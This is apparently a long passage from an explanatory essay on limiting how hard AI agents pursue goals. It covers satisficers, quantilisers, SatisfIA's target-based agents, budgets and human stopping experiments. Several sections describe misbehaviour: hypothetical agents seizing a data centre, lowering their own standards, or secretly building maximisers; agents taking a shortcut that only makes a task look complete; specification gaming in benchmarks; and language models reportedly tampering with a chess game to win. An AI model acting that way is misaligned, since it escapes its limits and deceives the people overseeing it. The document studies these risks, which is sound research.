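A designer could rule out more plans by adding further standards, much as Simon's satisficer sets separate standards for the size and rent of a flat. Armstrong pointed out that several standards can be combined into one. If the agent needs more than N₁ of U₁ and more than N₂ of U₂, it can look for a plan that gives the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂ a positive expected value. The combined agent is still a satisficer and can choose any plan that qualifies. A reader replied that each extra standard makes it harder to neglect the things the designer forgot, because many of the things people care about depend on one another. A plan that leaves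 everyone fed, housed and healthy can't do much damage to farmland, even if nobody listed farmland. This is plausible, but safety then depends on the list of standards rather than on the agent's willingness to settle for enough.

Another possible fix is to require the agent to stay satisfied. Armstrong tried to design such an agent without success. He wrote that once it reached its threshold, it could blind itself or switch itself off, because its expected utility can't fall if it receives no further information.

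### A standard that the agent cannot reach

So far we have assumed that the satisficer has at least one acceptable plan. If it has none, the rule "accept any plan above the threshold" gives it nothing to do, and the designer has to add another rule. If that rule is to get as close to the threshold as possible, the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser while it falls short.

Suppose the paperclip AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of a memory fault that no recount can reveal, and an initial 0.5 per cent chance of an ordinary miscount, which each recount cuts by 90 per cent. Recounting uses no time or resources, but the AI's chance of success stays below 99.5 per cent however often it recounts. The table compares three agents: one with a fixed standard of 99.4 per cent, one with a fixed standard of 99.9 per cent, and one whose standard starts at 99.9 per cent and falls by 0.1 percentage points after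 each recount that leaves its chance of success below the standard.

| Recounts | Chance of success | Fixed standard of 99.4% | Fixed standard of 99.9% | Falling standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | Continues | Continues | 99.9%: continues |
| 1 | 99.45% | Stops | Continues | 99.8%: continues |
| 2 | 99.495% | | Continues | 99.7%: continues |
| 3 | 99.4995% | | Continues | 99.6%: continues |
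| 4 | 99.49995% | | Continues | 99.5%: continues |
| 5 | 99.499995% | | Continues | 99.4%: stops |

The agent with the fixed standard of 99.9 per cent never stops. A maximiser that subtracted a penalty of 0.002 for each recount would stop after one, so an unreachable standard can make a satisficer more persistent than a maximiser. The satisficer would also stop if its standard applied to the result after subtracting penalties, because more recounts would then move it further from the standard. The danger comes from combining a fixed standard for the result with no penalty for pursuing it.

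A standard that ordinary means cannot meet can also push the agent towards extreme ones. Suppose the agent could raise its chance of success to 99.95 per cent by seizing a data centre and rebuilding its memory there. The agent with a standard of 99.4 per cent can ignore this option, but it is the only acceptable plan for the agent with a standard of 99.9 per cent. A threshold is therefore safest when it is low enough for many harmless plans to meet it, and a designer who raises it to get more reliable work may rule out those plans one by one.

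Lowering the standard, as Simon's satisficer does, lets the agent stop without proof that its goal is infeasible. But the agent is still unsafe at the start, because if it already knows about the data centre, it will seize it before the standard has fallen. The standard has to fall faster than the agent discovers drastic options, and a very capable agent may discover them quickly. A falling standard could also make the agent stop too early, especially if the agent can edit the standard, since it might reduce it to zero and be satisfied before doing any work.

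### What most goals have in common

The data centre was an invented example, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in certain environments, most goals give a maximiser a reason to stay alive and keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends this result, with proof, to many agents that aren't maximisers.

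Its simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes one way, and he can get either a cherry or an apple if he goes the other. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to death, the cherry and the apple in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of these, so a maximiser stays alive in the other four.

The general result works as follows.

1. Take a set A of outcomes, such as death, and a larger set B, such as the two fruits.
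2. Let θ be the setting that determines what the agent chooses. In this example θ is the list of values.
3. The agent is *retargetable* from A to B if, whenever it favours A, rearranging θ makes it favour B instead.
4. If each setting that favours A can be rearranged in n ways that favour B, and no two of these rearrangements produce the same setting, then at least n times as many rearrangements favour B as favour A.

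In Pac-Man's case n is 2, because we can swap the value of death with the value of either the cherry or the apple. If a robot could end up in one state by shutting down and in 999 others by staying on, n would be 999. Turner and Tadepalli call the move towards the larger set "power-seeking" because an agent that stays alive can still bring about many different outcomes.

The result covers any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes, including a satisficer that picks at random from everything above its threshold. The table gives the chance that Pac-Man dies under four rules. The last rule is for a satisficer that always considers death first and accepts it if it meets the threshold.

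| Value of death | Maximiser | Random choice among values of at least 5 | Random choice among all outcomes | Standard of 5, death considered first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 33% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 50% | 33% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Average | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |

Each row covers two of the six ways to assign the values to the outcomes. The threshold changes when Pac-Man dies but not how often he dies on average. The first three agents distinguish outcomes only by value, so across all six arrangements they choose each outcome a third of the time. If there were 999 ways to stay on and one way to shut down, a maximiser and a satisficer that chooses at random would each shut down in one arrangement out of a thousand, on average.

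The agent in the last column is also a satisficer, and is closer to Simon's because it takes the first acceptable option it comes to. It dies under four of the six arrangements, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A robot that considered "report to a person and shut down" before anything else would have a similar bias towards stopping, if its standard was low enough for that option to meet. Turner and Tadepalli's result is therefore a reason not to rely on a threshold alone, but it doesn't rule out every satisficer.

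The result also requires an agent that can choose among final outcomes and bring them about. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an old adventure game with five possible moves. If four of the moves are fatal, an agent that picks a move at random will probably die, but an agent that picks a final screen at random and knows how to reach it will probably survive and leave the first room, since far more screens lie outside that room. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the room whatever its reward, so the result doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli expected better algorithms to be easier to retarget and so more likely to seek power, though they presented much of this as speculation. They also said they had not proved that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

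### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticised the 2021 theorem and expected many of his objections to apply to its successors. He argued that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. If it values shutdown most, it shuts down, however many rearrangements would have made it do something else. Counting the rearrangements would tell us about real agents only if a slightly different design or training process could easily have produced one of them.

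He also devised a case where the count seems to give the wrong answer. It replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most arrangements of values favour going there. In Pac-Man's case, replacing death with ten harmless outcomes would raise that side's average share from one in three to ten in twelve.

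Thorstad argued that this creates a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would instead see that counting sheep in a thousand slightly different ways is much the same as shutting down, then the number of states doesn't determine what they do, and we can't infer that they will avoid shutdown because it is a single state. He thought the second answer more reasonable. It makes the theorem less useful for predicting what agents will do, because the result depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes.

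Thorstad also objected that keeping options open is a long way from disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't show that an AI would lack such concerns, but it does imply that a threshold can't replace them, because a threshold alone wouldn't stop a satisficer from robbing the bank.

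### Good enough by which measure?

A threshold also has to be set on something the designer can measure. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argued that any such measure will differ from what the designer wants. Developers can't write down every human preference as a formula, and training doesn't produce a system that perfectly satisfies even the formula they have. The difference may hardly matter when a system optimizes the measure weakly, but it can dominate when the system optimizes strongly. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once someone aims at it.

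For example, suppose an AI can choose from 1,000 plans. For 990 of them, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and reflect the plans' real worth. The other 10 exploit a flaw in the scoring and score 15 even though they do harm. A satisficer picks at random from the plans that meet its standard.

| Standard | Honest plans that qualify | Harmful plans that qualify | Chance of choosing a harmful plan |
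|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 495 | 10 | 2% |
| 7 | 297 | 10 | 3% |
| 9 | 99 | 10 | 9% |
| 9.9 | About 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 12 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

A maximiser always chooses a harmful plan. A satisficer rarely does if its standard is modest, but it always does if its standard is higher than any honest plan can achieve. A designer who sees only the scores can't tell that this limit is 10.

Maier and colleagues used recent mathematical results to describe how the effect of further optimisation depends on whether extreme errors in the measure are more common than extreme real successes. Optimisation continues to help if real successes are more common, but becomes useless or harmful if errors are, and in the worst case the loss has no limit. Since developers can't express the real goal mathematically, they can't find out in advance which case they are in. Maier and colleagues concluded that developers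 of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation, which they could impose by ending training early or restricting the size of the model. This limit applies to the process that produces the AI and doesn't determine when a finished AI should stop working on a task, though anyone who sets a standard for a finished AI faces the same uncertainty.

If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell whether a limit leaves a safety margin. A lower standard is also not always safer. If the harmful plans in the example scored 6 instead of 15, a standard of 7 would exclude all ten, but a standard of 5 would let them in. Maier and colleagues acknowledged that the mathematical results cover only particular families of probability distributions and include cases in which optimisation remains useful. They argued that such cases are unlikely for general-purpose AI because its measures leave out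 so many things, but this is a judgement, not part of the proofs.

Thorstad doubted that errors in the goal would be so severe. Simple systems do exploit their instructions, but language models understand a good deal about what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it is weaker evidence of what a model does while pursuing a goal on its own. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told language models to win against a chess program. The models often tampered with the game once they had inferred that they couldn't win legally.

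## AI designs meant to limit how hard a goal is pursued

An AI that has to meet a threshold can choose any plan that meets it, however extreme. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, an agent that mostly sticks to ordinary plans. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser would pick at random from the better strategies that human traders use.

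### Drawing from the top tenth

The algorithm works as follows.

1. The designer supplies a *base distribution*, a source of actions that are safe on average, such as records of what people do.
2. The agent ranks these actions by how well they score on its goal.
3. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q and draws one action from it at random.

With q = 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches 0, it tends toward choosing the highest-scoring action that anyone in the base ever takes.

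If one in 10,000 of the traders' strategies would crash the market, an agent that copied the traders would cause a crash one time in 10,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 discards nine tenths of the strategies and uses the rest ten times as often, so it would cause a crash at most one time in 1,000. A maximiser would crash the market every time if doing so earned the most.

The same reasoning limits every kind of harm. Let D(a) be the chance that the base produces action a, Q(a) the chance that the quantiliser chooses it, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. An action in the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q, or less if it lies on the boundary, and any other action has Q(a) = 0. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

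Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)·h(a).

The expected harm from the quantiliser is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from the base, or ten times for q = 0.1. This bound holds even if the agent doesn't know which actions are harmful.

A smaller q gives better scores but a weaker limit on harm. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and actions from the base cause an average of 1 unit of harm that the score doesn't count. In the worst case, the best-scoring actions cause all of this harm.

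| q | Average score | Highest possible expected harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1,000 | About −900 |

A designer who watches only the score sees an improvement in every row. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. It also asks how a designer could estimate the hidden harm. The estimate matters because if the base does 10 units of harm instead of 1, the guaranteed result for q = 0.1 falls from 85 to −5.

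Even so, a fraction is safer than a fixed standard when the designer doesn't know what honest plans can achieve. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, ten harmful plans outscored every honest one, and a satisficer whose standard was too high always chose one of those ten. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that weights all 1,000 plans equally picks at random from the best 100, so it has a 10 per cent chance of choosing a harmful plan, however low the honest plans score.

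### Where the guarantee runs out

How well the limit works depends on the base. Records of human behaviour are a natural choice, but they contain no successes at tasks that nobody has managed, so even the top tenth of human attempts at such a task are failures.

The score must also not overlook large benefits. Suppose half of the traders' strategies steady the market, a benefit of 1,000, and half unsettle it, a harm of 1,000, so the average net effect is zero. If the unsettling strategies are more profitable, the quantiliser uses only those and does 1,000 units of harm. This stays within the limit because the base does 500 units of harm on average before benefits are subtracted, but a designer who looks only at the net effect of human trading would not expect it.

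*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) identifies which strategy has the best guarantee in each case. If the benefits that the score overlooks have a limit, no strategy has a better guarantee than a suitably chosen quantiliser. If the overlooked harm has a limit but the overlooked benefits don't, either imitation or maximising is better. If neither has a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

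Carey then tried quantilisers on three tasks where the score differed from the real aim. In the first, a car between two hills was meant to reach the finish line quickly but was scored on how far right it was, so a maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a simulated hopping robot was meant to move forward but was scored on leaning forward, and it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely and scored points.

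Carey built the quantilisers by training networks to imitate only the best-scoring human demonstrations. They did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilisation outperformed the baselines is therefore too strong.

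Pinball should have been the best case because it was the only one of the three tasks where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey pointed out that a real quantiliser has only a sample of the base and imitates it imperfectly. The sample shrinks quickly as q falls. The best 1 per cent of 380 pinball games is about four, while the best 1 per cent of 3,835 hopping attempts is about 38.

### Many small choices

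The limit of 1/q applies to each choice separately. Suppose a clerk who has made 100 paperclips recounts them 5 per cent of the time and otherwise goes home, with the same odds after each recount. A quantiliser based on the clerk's behaviour, with the goal of being sure there are 100 paperclips, ranks recounting above going home. With q = 0.1 it recounts half the time, so it makes one recount on average before going home. With q = 0.05 it recounts every time, so it never goes home.

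Harm can build up in the same way. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual steps in a row, and an ordinary person would take each step one time in ten. People would cause the disaster one time in 100,000, but a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses step by step will take all five if each scores best at the time.

The agent can avoid this by choosing among whole plans. In the clerk's case, a quantiliser with q = 0.05 would choose from the evenings with at least one recount, and only 5 per cent of those include a second. With q = 0.1, a quantiliser choosing among whole plans would cause the five-step disaster at most one time in 10,000. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, but the agent doesn't need to list them all. It can draw 1,000 whole plans from the base and pick at random from the best 100, and the limit still holds. This method assumes someone has enough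 examples of whole plans, including how people respond when things go wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, left open the question of when a quantiliser that acts repeatedly could adjust its own threshold as it goes.

*Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantiliser that improves itself or builds new agents has no special reason to ensure that the result is a quantiliser. The limit partly addresses this, because if people in the base build a maximiser one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 does so at most one time in 100,000. The limit is less reassuring if the people in the base are AI engineers, who would probably build maximisers more often.

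When a quantiliser stops depends on its base distribution. If the goal is endless and persistence improves the score, it works about as long as the more persistent people do. If the goal is all-or-nothing and no action in the base can reach it, every action scores zero. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, the agent breaks such ties by choosing actions in the same proportions as the base, so it gives up about as often as an ordinary person facing the same hopeless task.

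### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

Quantilisers still treat a higher score as better. SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, instead designs agents that aim for a target they can miss by getting too much or too little. In the simplest version, the target is a value that the agent's total result should equal on average.

Suppose the target is 10 and the agent has two actions, worth 4 and 16. It takes the better one with probability p, where

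4(1 − p) + 16p = 10, so p = (10 − 4)/(16 − 4) = ½.

For a target of 7, p would be ¼. An agent can meet a target if and only if the target lies between the lowest and highest averages it could get, since a suitable mixture of behaviours gives any average in that range.

The SatisfIA project's algorithm looks for actions between the two extremes, because mixing the extremes would be a terrible way to meet a target. In the project's example, an agent asked to restore the earth's pre-industrial temperature could meet that target on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

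1. Before it starts, the agent works out the lowest and highest average totals it could still get in each situation and after each action.
2. It gives every action its own target. This is the current target if the action still allows it, and otherwise the nearest value that the action allows.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and one whose target is no lower, and chooses between them at random so that the average is right.
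4. When it sees the result, it sets its next target at the same relative position in the new range.

In one of the project's examples, the agent shops for apples. It can walk to the market or take public transport, which fails to get it there in time on one trip in three. At the market it can buy 3 or 6 apples. On average, it can therefore bring home 3 to 6 apples if it walks and 2 to 4 if it takes public transport. If the target is 3, the agent may do either. If it walks, it buys 3 apples. If it takes public transport, its target is halfway between 2 and 4, so at the market it aims halfway between 3 and 6 and tosses a coin to decide which number to buy. It then has a one in three chance each of coming home with 0, 3 or 6 apples.

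Both trips average three apples, but only one reliably provides three. The same problem affects how the agent updates its target from one step to the next. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) gives an example with a target of 10 in which the agent subtracts what it has already received. Half the time it can't avoid a total of 15, and otherwise it finishes with exactly 10, so it averages 12.5. Keeping the relative position corrects the average by making the agent aim for 5 whenever it misses the 15. But then it never gets 10, and a person who needed ten apples would prefer subtraction. SatisfIA suggests favouring actions that keep the total close to the target, while leaving some randomness.

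### Several targets at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several measures. A user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for no more than €10 altogether. The target is then the region of all acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and euros.

For two measures, the algorithm looks for three ways of behaving whose average results form a triangle around an acceptable point. Suppose those averages are 0 apples for €0, 12 apples for €12 and 12 apples for €24. An agent that followed the three with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 would average 8 apples for €10, so that target is feasible. The agent uses the triangle to check that it can still get back on target after an action, but it doesn't have to behave in any of the three ways. At each step, it moves and shrinks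 the target region to keep the region within reach.

Dima and colleagues proved that this always works if the target region is feasible, the agent knows the probability of each possible outcome of its actions, and the task has finitely many situations, none of which can recur. The computing time per step grows only moderately with the number of measures. They couldn't prove how long it takes to find the triangle, or its equivalent for more measures, but experiments in small random worlds suggested that the number of attempts is roughly proportional to the number of measures.

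The measures can also be probabilities. A designer could ask for at least a 95 per cent chance of delivering a parcel and at most a 1 per cent chance of breaking it. This suits goals that an agent can't confirm it has achieved, because the agent has no reason to seek the last 5 per cent of certainty.

### What the agent does with its freedom

Many different plans meet a typical target, so an agent with a target has much the same freedom as the satisficer that turned the universe into cream cheese. SatisfIA uses this freedom for safety, by preferring plans that score well on general measures such as how much they change the world. Such measures are hard to write, as the project's example shows. An agent has a week to end up with 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. An obvious safe plan is to pick two a day.

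Under one measure, the agent had to keep its target near the middle of what was still possible. It picked six apples on each of the first two days, because once it had most of the apples, the rest of its target was nearer the middle. Under a second measure, which favoured moderate daily amounts, it picked nothing for four days, two apples on the fifth and six on each of the last two. Under the sum of the two measures, it picked six apples, then four, then two, then one.

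The SatisfIA team blamed these failures on measures that look only one step ahead. It has proposed measures that look further, such as *disordering potential*, which estimates how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried or malfunctioned. The team also warns that any list of safety measures may be incomplete, so an agent that strictly optimised the list would have another faulty objective. Dima and colleagues recommend choosing actions partly at random, since a random adequate action is very unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

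An agent could also meet its target by getting something else to maximise for it. SatisfIA acknowledges this possibility and leaves it for later work. An agent with an upper limit has less reason to build a maximiser than Armstrong's satisficer does, because a maximiser would usually overshoot that limit. But the agent could still build one and switch it off at the right moment.

Once the agent has met its target, it stops if the target will stay met without further action. If it has overshot an exact target, it has a reason to undo some of its work. With 16 apples and a target of 14, it would eat two. A target range of 14 to 20 apples avoids this. Replacing an endless goal such as "earn as much as possible" with a target such as "earn between €1,000 and €1,200" also gives the agent a goal it can complete.

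An unreachable target is more dangerous. In Dumas's algorithm, an agent whose actions all fall short of the target takes the one with the highest value. With actions worth 4 and 16 and a target of 20, it always takes the 16, as a maximiser would. Dumas later proposed keeping the agent away from the ends of its range. If it could use only the middle 80 per cent, it would aim for 14.8 instead of 16. An agent that computes its range beforehand could also report that the target is out of reach before it acts. This check is possible in the simple world that Dima and colleagues assume, but not in general planning problems.

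### Learning to hit a target

Most AI systems have no complete model of their world and have to learn from experience. In *Q-learning*, a standard method for doing this, an agent estimates the total reward it can expect after each action and corrects the estimate as results come in. Dumas spent a two-month internship with Heitzig adapting Q-learning to targets.

His first version fixed a relative position λ between the lowest and highest estimates, with 0 for minimising and 1 for maximising. When the agent's actions affected only its immediate reward, λ determined the average total in a simple way. In other settings it didn't, so a designer could predict little from λ about what the agent would achieve. In one small example the average total was 20λ², so an agent with λ = 0.5 averaged 5 out of a possible 20 instead of 10.

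The version with an explicit target had trouble because its estimates were often wrong. A maximiser only needs to know which action is best. If it underestimates everything by half, so that actions worth 4 and 16 look like 2 and 8, it still chooses correctly. An agent with a target of 10 and the same estimates believes that 10 is out of reach, so it takes the action worth 16 every time.

Something like this happened in training on a repeated slot-machine task. The agent began each round with the best-paying options and overshot. Later in training, it learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of the round. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a post about the same project, reports that simple subtraction gave more stable results than keeping the relative position, although only the second method is correct in theory. A revised method did as well as subtraction on the slot machines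 and a boat race after a million training steps instead of 100,000. It still did poorly when the agent had to cross an empty room. Dumas suspected that the part of the system that learned low values had mostly stayed in one corner and so had learned little about the rest of the room, but he hadn't tested this.

He concluded that the method wasn't yet stable enough to replace maximising. SatisfIA then switched from learning to planning with a known model. The team also thinks programmers should write the decision rule rather than let it emerge from training. This would rule out an agent made of a single large neural network, so the proofs don't apply to one.

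Other researchers have continued to combine targets with learning, though not always to restrain the finished agent. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, put reaching an aspiration level ahead of maximising reward, and adjusted how much the agent explores according to how often it reaches that level. Çiftçi (2025), in *Sat-EnQ*, used satisficing only early in training, when maximising tends to exaggerate errors in the estimates. This may make training more reliable, but the agent optimises aggressively after that phase and so ends up as a maximiser.

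### Set points and diminishing returns

Designers can also build the limit into what the agent values. A thermostat has a *set point*, and being above or below it is bad. SatisfIA suggests a similar target for a climate-managing AI, which should keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's output. Another option is *diminishing returns*, where more is always better but each addition is worth less than the last.

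These similar-sounding designs limit effort very differently. The table shows how many paperclips a maximiser makes under four measures of value, if it can count the paperclips perfectly.

| Value of x clips | A clip costs 0.1 | A clip costs 0.001 | Clips cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 10 × ln x | 100 | 10,000 | No limit |
| x up to 100, then constant | 100 | 100 | 100 or more |
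| −(x − 100)² | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With diminishing returns (the second row), the agent stops when the next clip is worth less than it costs. If better technology makes clips a hundred times cheaper, the agent makes a hundred times as many. The set point in the last row doesn't depend on the cost. It also removes the third row's indifference between 100 clips and a billion.

A set point doesn't remove the problem of uncertainty. If the agent isn't sure of the number of clips, its expected loss is

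E[(x − 100)²] = (E[x] − 100)² + Var(x),

where Var(x), the variance, measures how uncertain the number is. An agent that expects exactly 100 clips can still reduce its loss by recounting, or by controlling whatever might add or remove a clip. A real thermostat does nothing of the kind because it can't plan. A set point also has to be maintained, so the goal is never finished, though keeping to it may take little work.

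Having several goals limits how hard an agent pursues each one, because each hour spent on one is lost to the others. Suppose an agent has ten hours a day for two jobs, each worth the square root of the hours it gets. Five hours on each job is worth 4.47 in total, while ten hours on one is worth 3.16. The agent therefore stops working on each job after five hours, but it still uses all ten hours and would use more if it could get them. With a set point of four hours for each job, it would finish both and have no use for the last two hours.

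This balance fails when one of the goals is out of reach. Suppose an agent has ten hours for two jobs, one needing 40 hours and the other four, and its loss for each job is the square of the hours missing. If it completes the short job and gives six hours to the long one, its total loss is 34² = 1,156. If it gives all ten hours to the long job, its total loss is 30² + 4² = 916. It therefore abandons the job it could have finished, because an hour of work reduces the loss more when the gap is larger.

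A loss that levels off as the gap grows has the opposite effect. If the loss for a gap of g hours is 1 − e⁻ᵍ, closing the gap on the short job reduces the loss by 0.98, while six hours on the long one reduce it by almost nothing. The agent finishes the short job and, if work carries any penalty, gives up on the long one. But an agent that looks only an hour ahead may also give up on jobs that it could finish. The first hour of an eight-hour job reduces the loss by only 0.0006, though completing the job would reduce it by almost 1.

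### Fixed budgets

A budget stops an agent even if its goal is endless, infeasible or unconfirmable, because the limit doesn't depend on the goal. The designer sets a limit B on time, money or computing steps. Each action uses some of this budget, and the agent stops when too little is left for another. If every action uses at least c, the agent takes at most B/c actions. Without that minimum, an agent could take infinitely many actions within its budget. Eve could decide about infinitely many pieces of apple within an hour because each decision took half as long as the one before.

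The budget has to be a hard limit, because an agent that only has to keep its average spending to €100 or less could still take a one-in-ten chance of spending €1,000 and otherwise spend nothing.

A fixed budget does not change with the stakes or the evidence. For the woman with the damaged disk, a budget of 20 attempts is far too large if the file is worth €10. If the file is worth €1,000,000, the same budget is too small and leaves her on average more than €5,700 worse off than the best limit would. A budget works better as an outer limit on a rule that responds to evidence than it does on its own.

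A budget also doesn't control what the agent does before the budget runs out. Deleting a database takes one command. An agent can also spend its last few minutes starting a program that runs for years, unless the budget covers anything the agent starts.

An impact budget tries to limit such effects directly. It could cap one of SatisfIA's safety measures, the expected distance between the state of the world at the start of a task and at the end. But someone has to define that distance, and a simple definition treats curing a patient and poisoning one as equally large changes. The measure also misses damage to anything the definition leaves out.

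A budget of attempts can even make bad behaviour more attractive near the end. Suppose a maximiser has a limited number of attempts at a task and estimates that each has a 20 per cent chance of success. It can also use an attempt to take a *shortcut*, which makes the task look complete but breaks its instructions or defeats the task's purpose. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and the shortcut is worth 0.9 after a penalty of 0.1 set by the designer. With two attempts left, trying honestly and keeping the shortcut in reserve is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, so the agent tries honestly. With one left, an honest attempt is worth only 0.2, so it takes the shortcut. If the task is impossible, every honest attempt fails and the agent always ends with the shortcut. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise the penalty above 0.8 or give the agent more credit for stopping and reporting the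 problem than for taking the shortcut.

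## Experiments on how people and animals give up

Researchers can measure how well people decide when to stop by giving them a problem with a known best solution. Many have used the *secretary problem*, in which an employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order and wants only the best one. She can rank each applicant against those she has already seen, but she must hire or reject each one right after the interview and can't return to anyone she has rejected.

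### Hiring too soon

The best rule is to reject roughly the first 37 per cent of applicants and then hire the next one who is better than all the earlier ones. With 40 applicants, the employer should reject the first 15, which gives her a 38 per cent chance of hiring the best applicant.

Seale and Rapoport (1997), in *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, had people play this game repeatedly with 40 or 80 applicants and compared their choices with three simple rules. The first was to reject a set number of applicants and then take the next one who was the best so far. Another was to count only the applicants who were the best so far when they appeared, and take, for example, the third of these. The last was to wait for a long run of applicants who fell short of an earlier one, and then take the next who was the best so far. The first rule, which has the same form as the optimal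 strategy, described most players best. But players tended to stop too early, because they rejected too few applicants before they were ready to hire.

A player loses little by this mistake unless she makes it badly. The table shows what the first rule achieves with 40 applicants.

| Applicants rejected at the start | Chance of hiring the best | Average number of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 16 |
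| 10 | 36% | 24 |
| 15 | 38% | 30 |
| 20 | 35% | 34 |

Seale and Rapoport suggested that players might dislike continuing, for example because it bores them. Even a very slight dislike could be enough to justify stopping earlier. Rejecting the first 10 applicants instead of the first 15 saves about six interviews and lowers the chance of success by two percentage points, so it suits anyone who would give up 1/300 of the prize to avoid an interview.

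Boredom can't explain everything, though. In one experiment, people were charged for each option they inspected and could try to go back to earlier ones. They searched longer than was optimal, whereas boredom should have made them stop too soon.

People may also stop too early because they misjudge the applicants. *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs* describes two experiments in which participants earned more for choosing better applicants, instead of being paid only for choosing the best. They again stopped too early, and they overestimated how good the early applicants were. They behaved as if they had several thresholds, accepting an applicant who was the best so far quite early, but one who was second-best so far only later.

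Practice seems to help only when people can learn something about the odds from it. In *Learning To Stop Searching*, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had found no improvement with repetition, even when they offered richer feedback and money. Seale and Rapoport's players saw only ranks, which carry no information from one game to the next. *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, explains that Goldstein and colleagues instead showed players each option's actual value. These players could learn what a high value looked like, and after a few games they stopped at nearly the best time.

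### Learning how long to wait

Someone waiting for a bus that may never come also has to decide when to stop, but she is waiting for only one thing. Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable studied this kind of decision in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012). Participants waited for tokens to become valuable, and at any moment could trade a token for a small sum and start on the next.

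For one group, every delay up to 12 seconds was equally likely. The longer a participant had waited, the less time remained on average, so the best policy was never to give up. For another group, most delays were short but some lasted up to 90 seconds. A token that hadn't paid after about two seconds would probably take much longer, so it was best to give up then. Nobody told the participants which kind of delays they faced, but those in the second group learned to give up sooner.

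The best policy depends on the delays, as a simpler example shows. Suppose a new token takes 2 seconds to appear, half of all tokens pay after 2 seconds, and giving up pays nothing. If the other half pay after 6 seconds, a person who always waits collects 10 payments a minute, while a person who gives up after 2 seconds collects 7.5. If the other half pay after 60 seconds, the person who always waits collects fewer than two a minute, while the person who gives up still collects 7.5.

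*The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* reports the same kind of learning. By the end, stressed participants waited about 6.5 seconds longer on average where waiting was worthwhile than where it wasn't. Stress had no detectable effect on how well people adapted.

How long people persist also depends on what they could earn elsewhere. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, participants gave up sooner when rewards generally came faster, as they should, because each second of waiting then meant forgoing more money. They also gave up sooner after a sugary drink, which is harder to explain in terms of earnings per minute. The authors attribute this to a greater dislike of risk.

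These experiments make some apparent failures of willpower look reasonable. Someone who starts waiting and then gives up may have learned from the wait itself that it is likely to be long. But the participants had dozens of quick tries at the same problem, while someone who spends six years on a novel gets very few.

### Throwing good money after bad

A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort that the agent can't recover, such as the €2.50 that the woman with the damaged disk has already spent. It shouldn't affect the decision whether to continue, but Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer argued in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985) that it often does.

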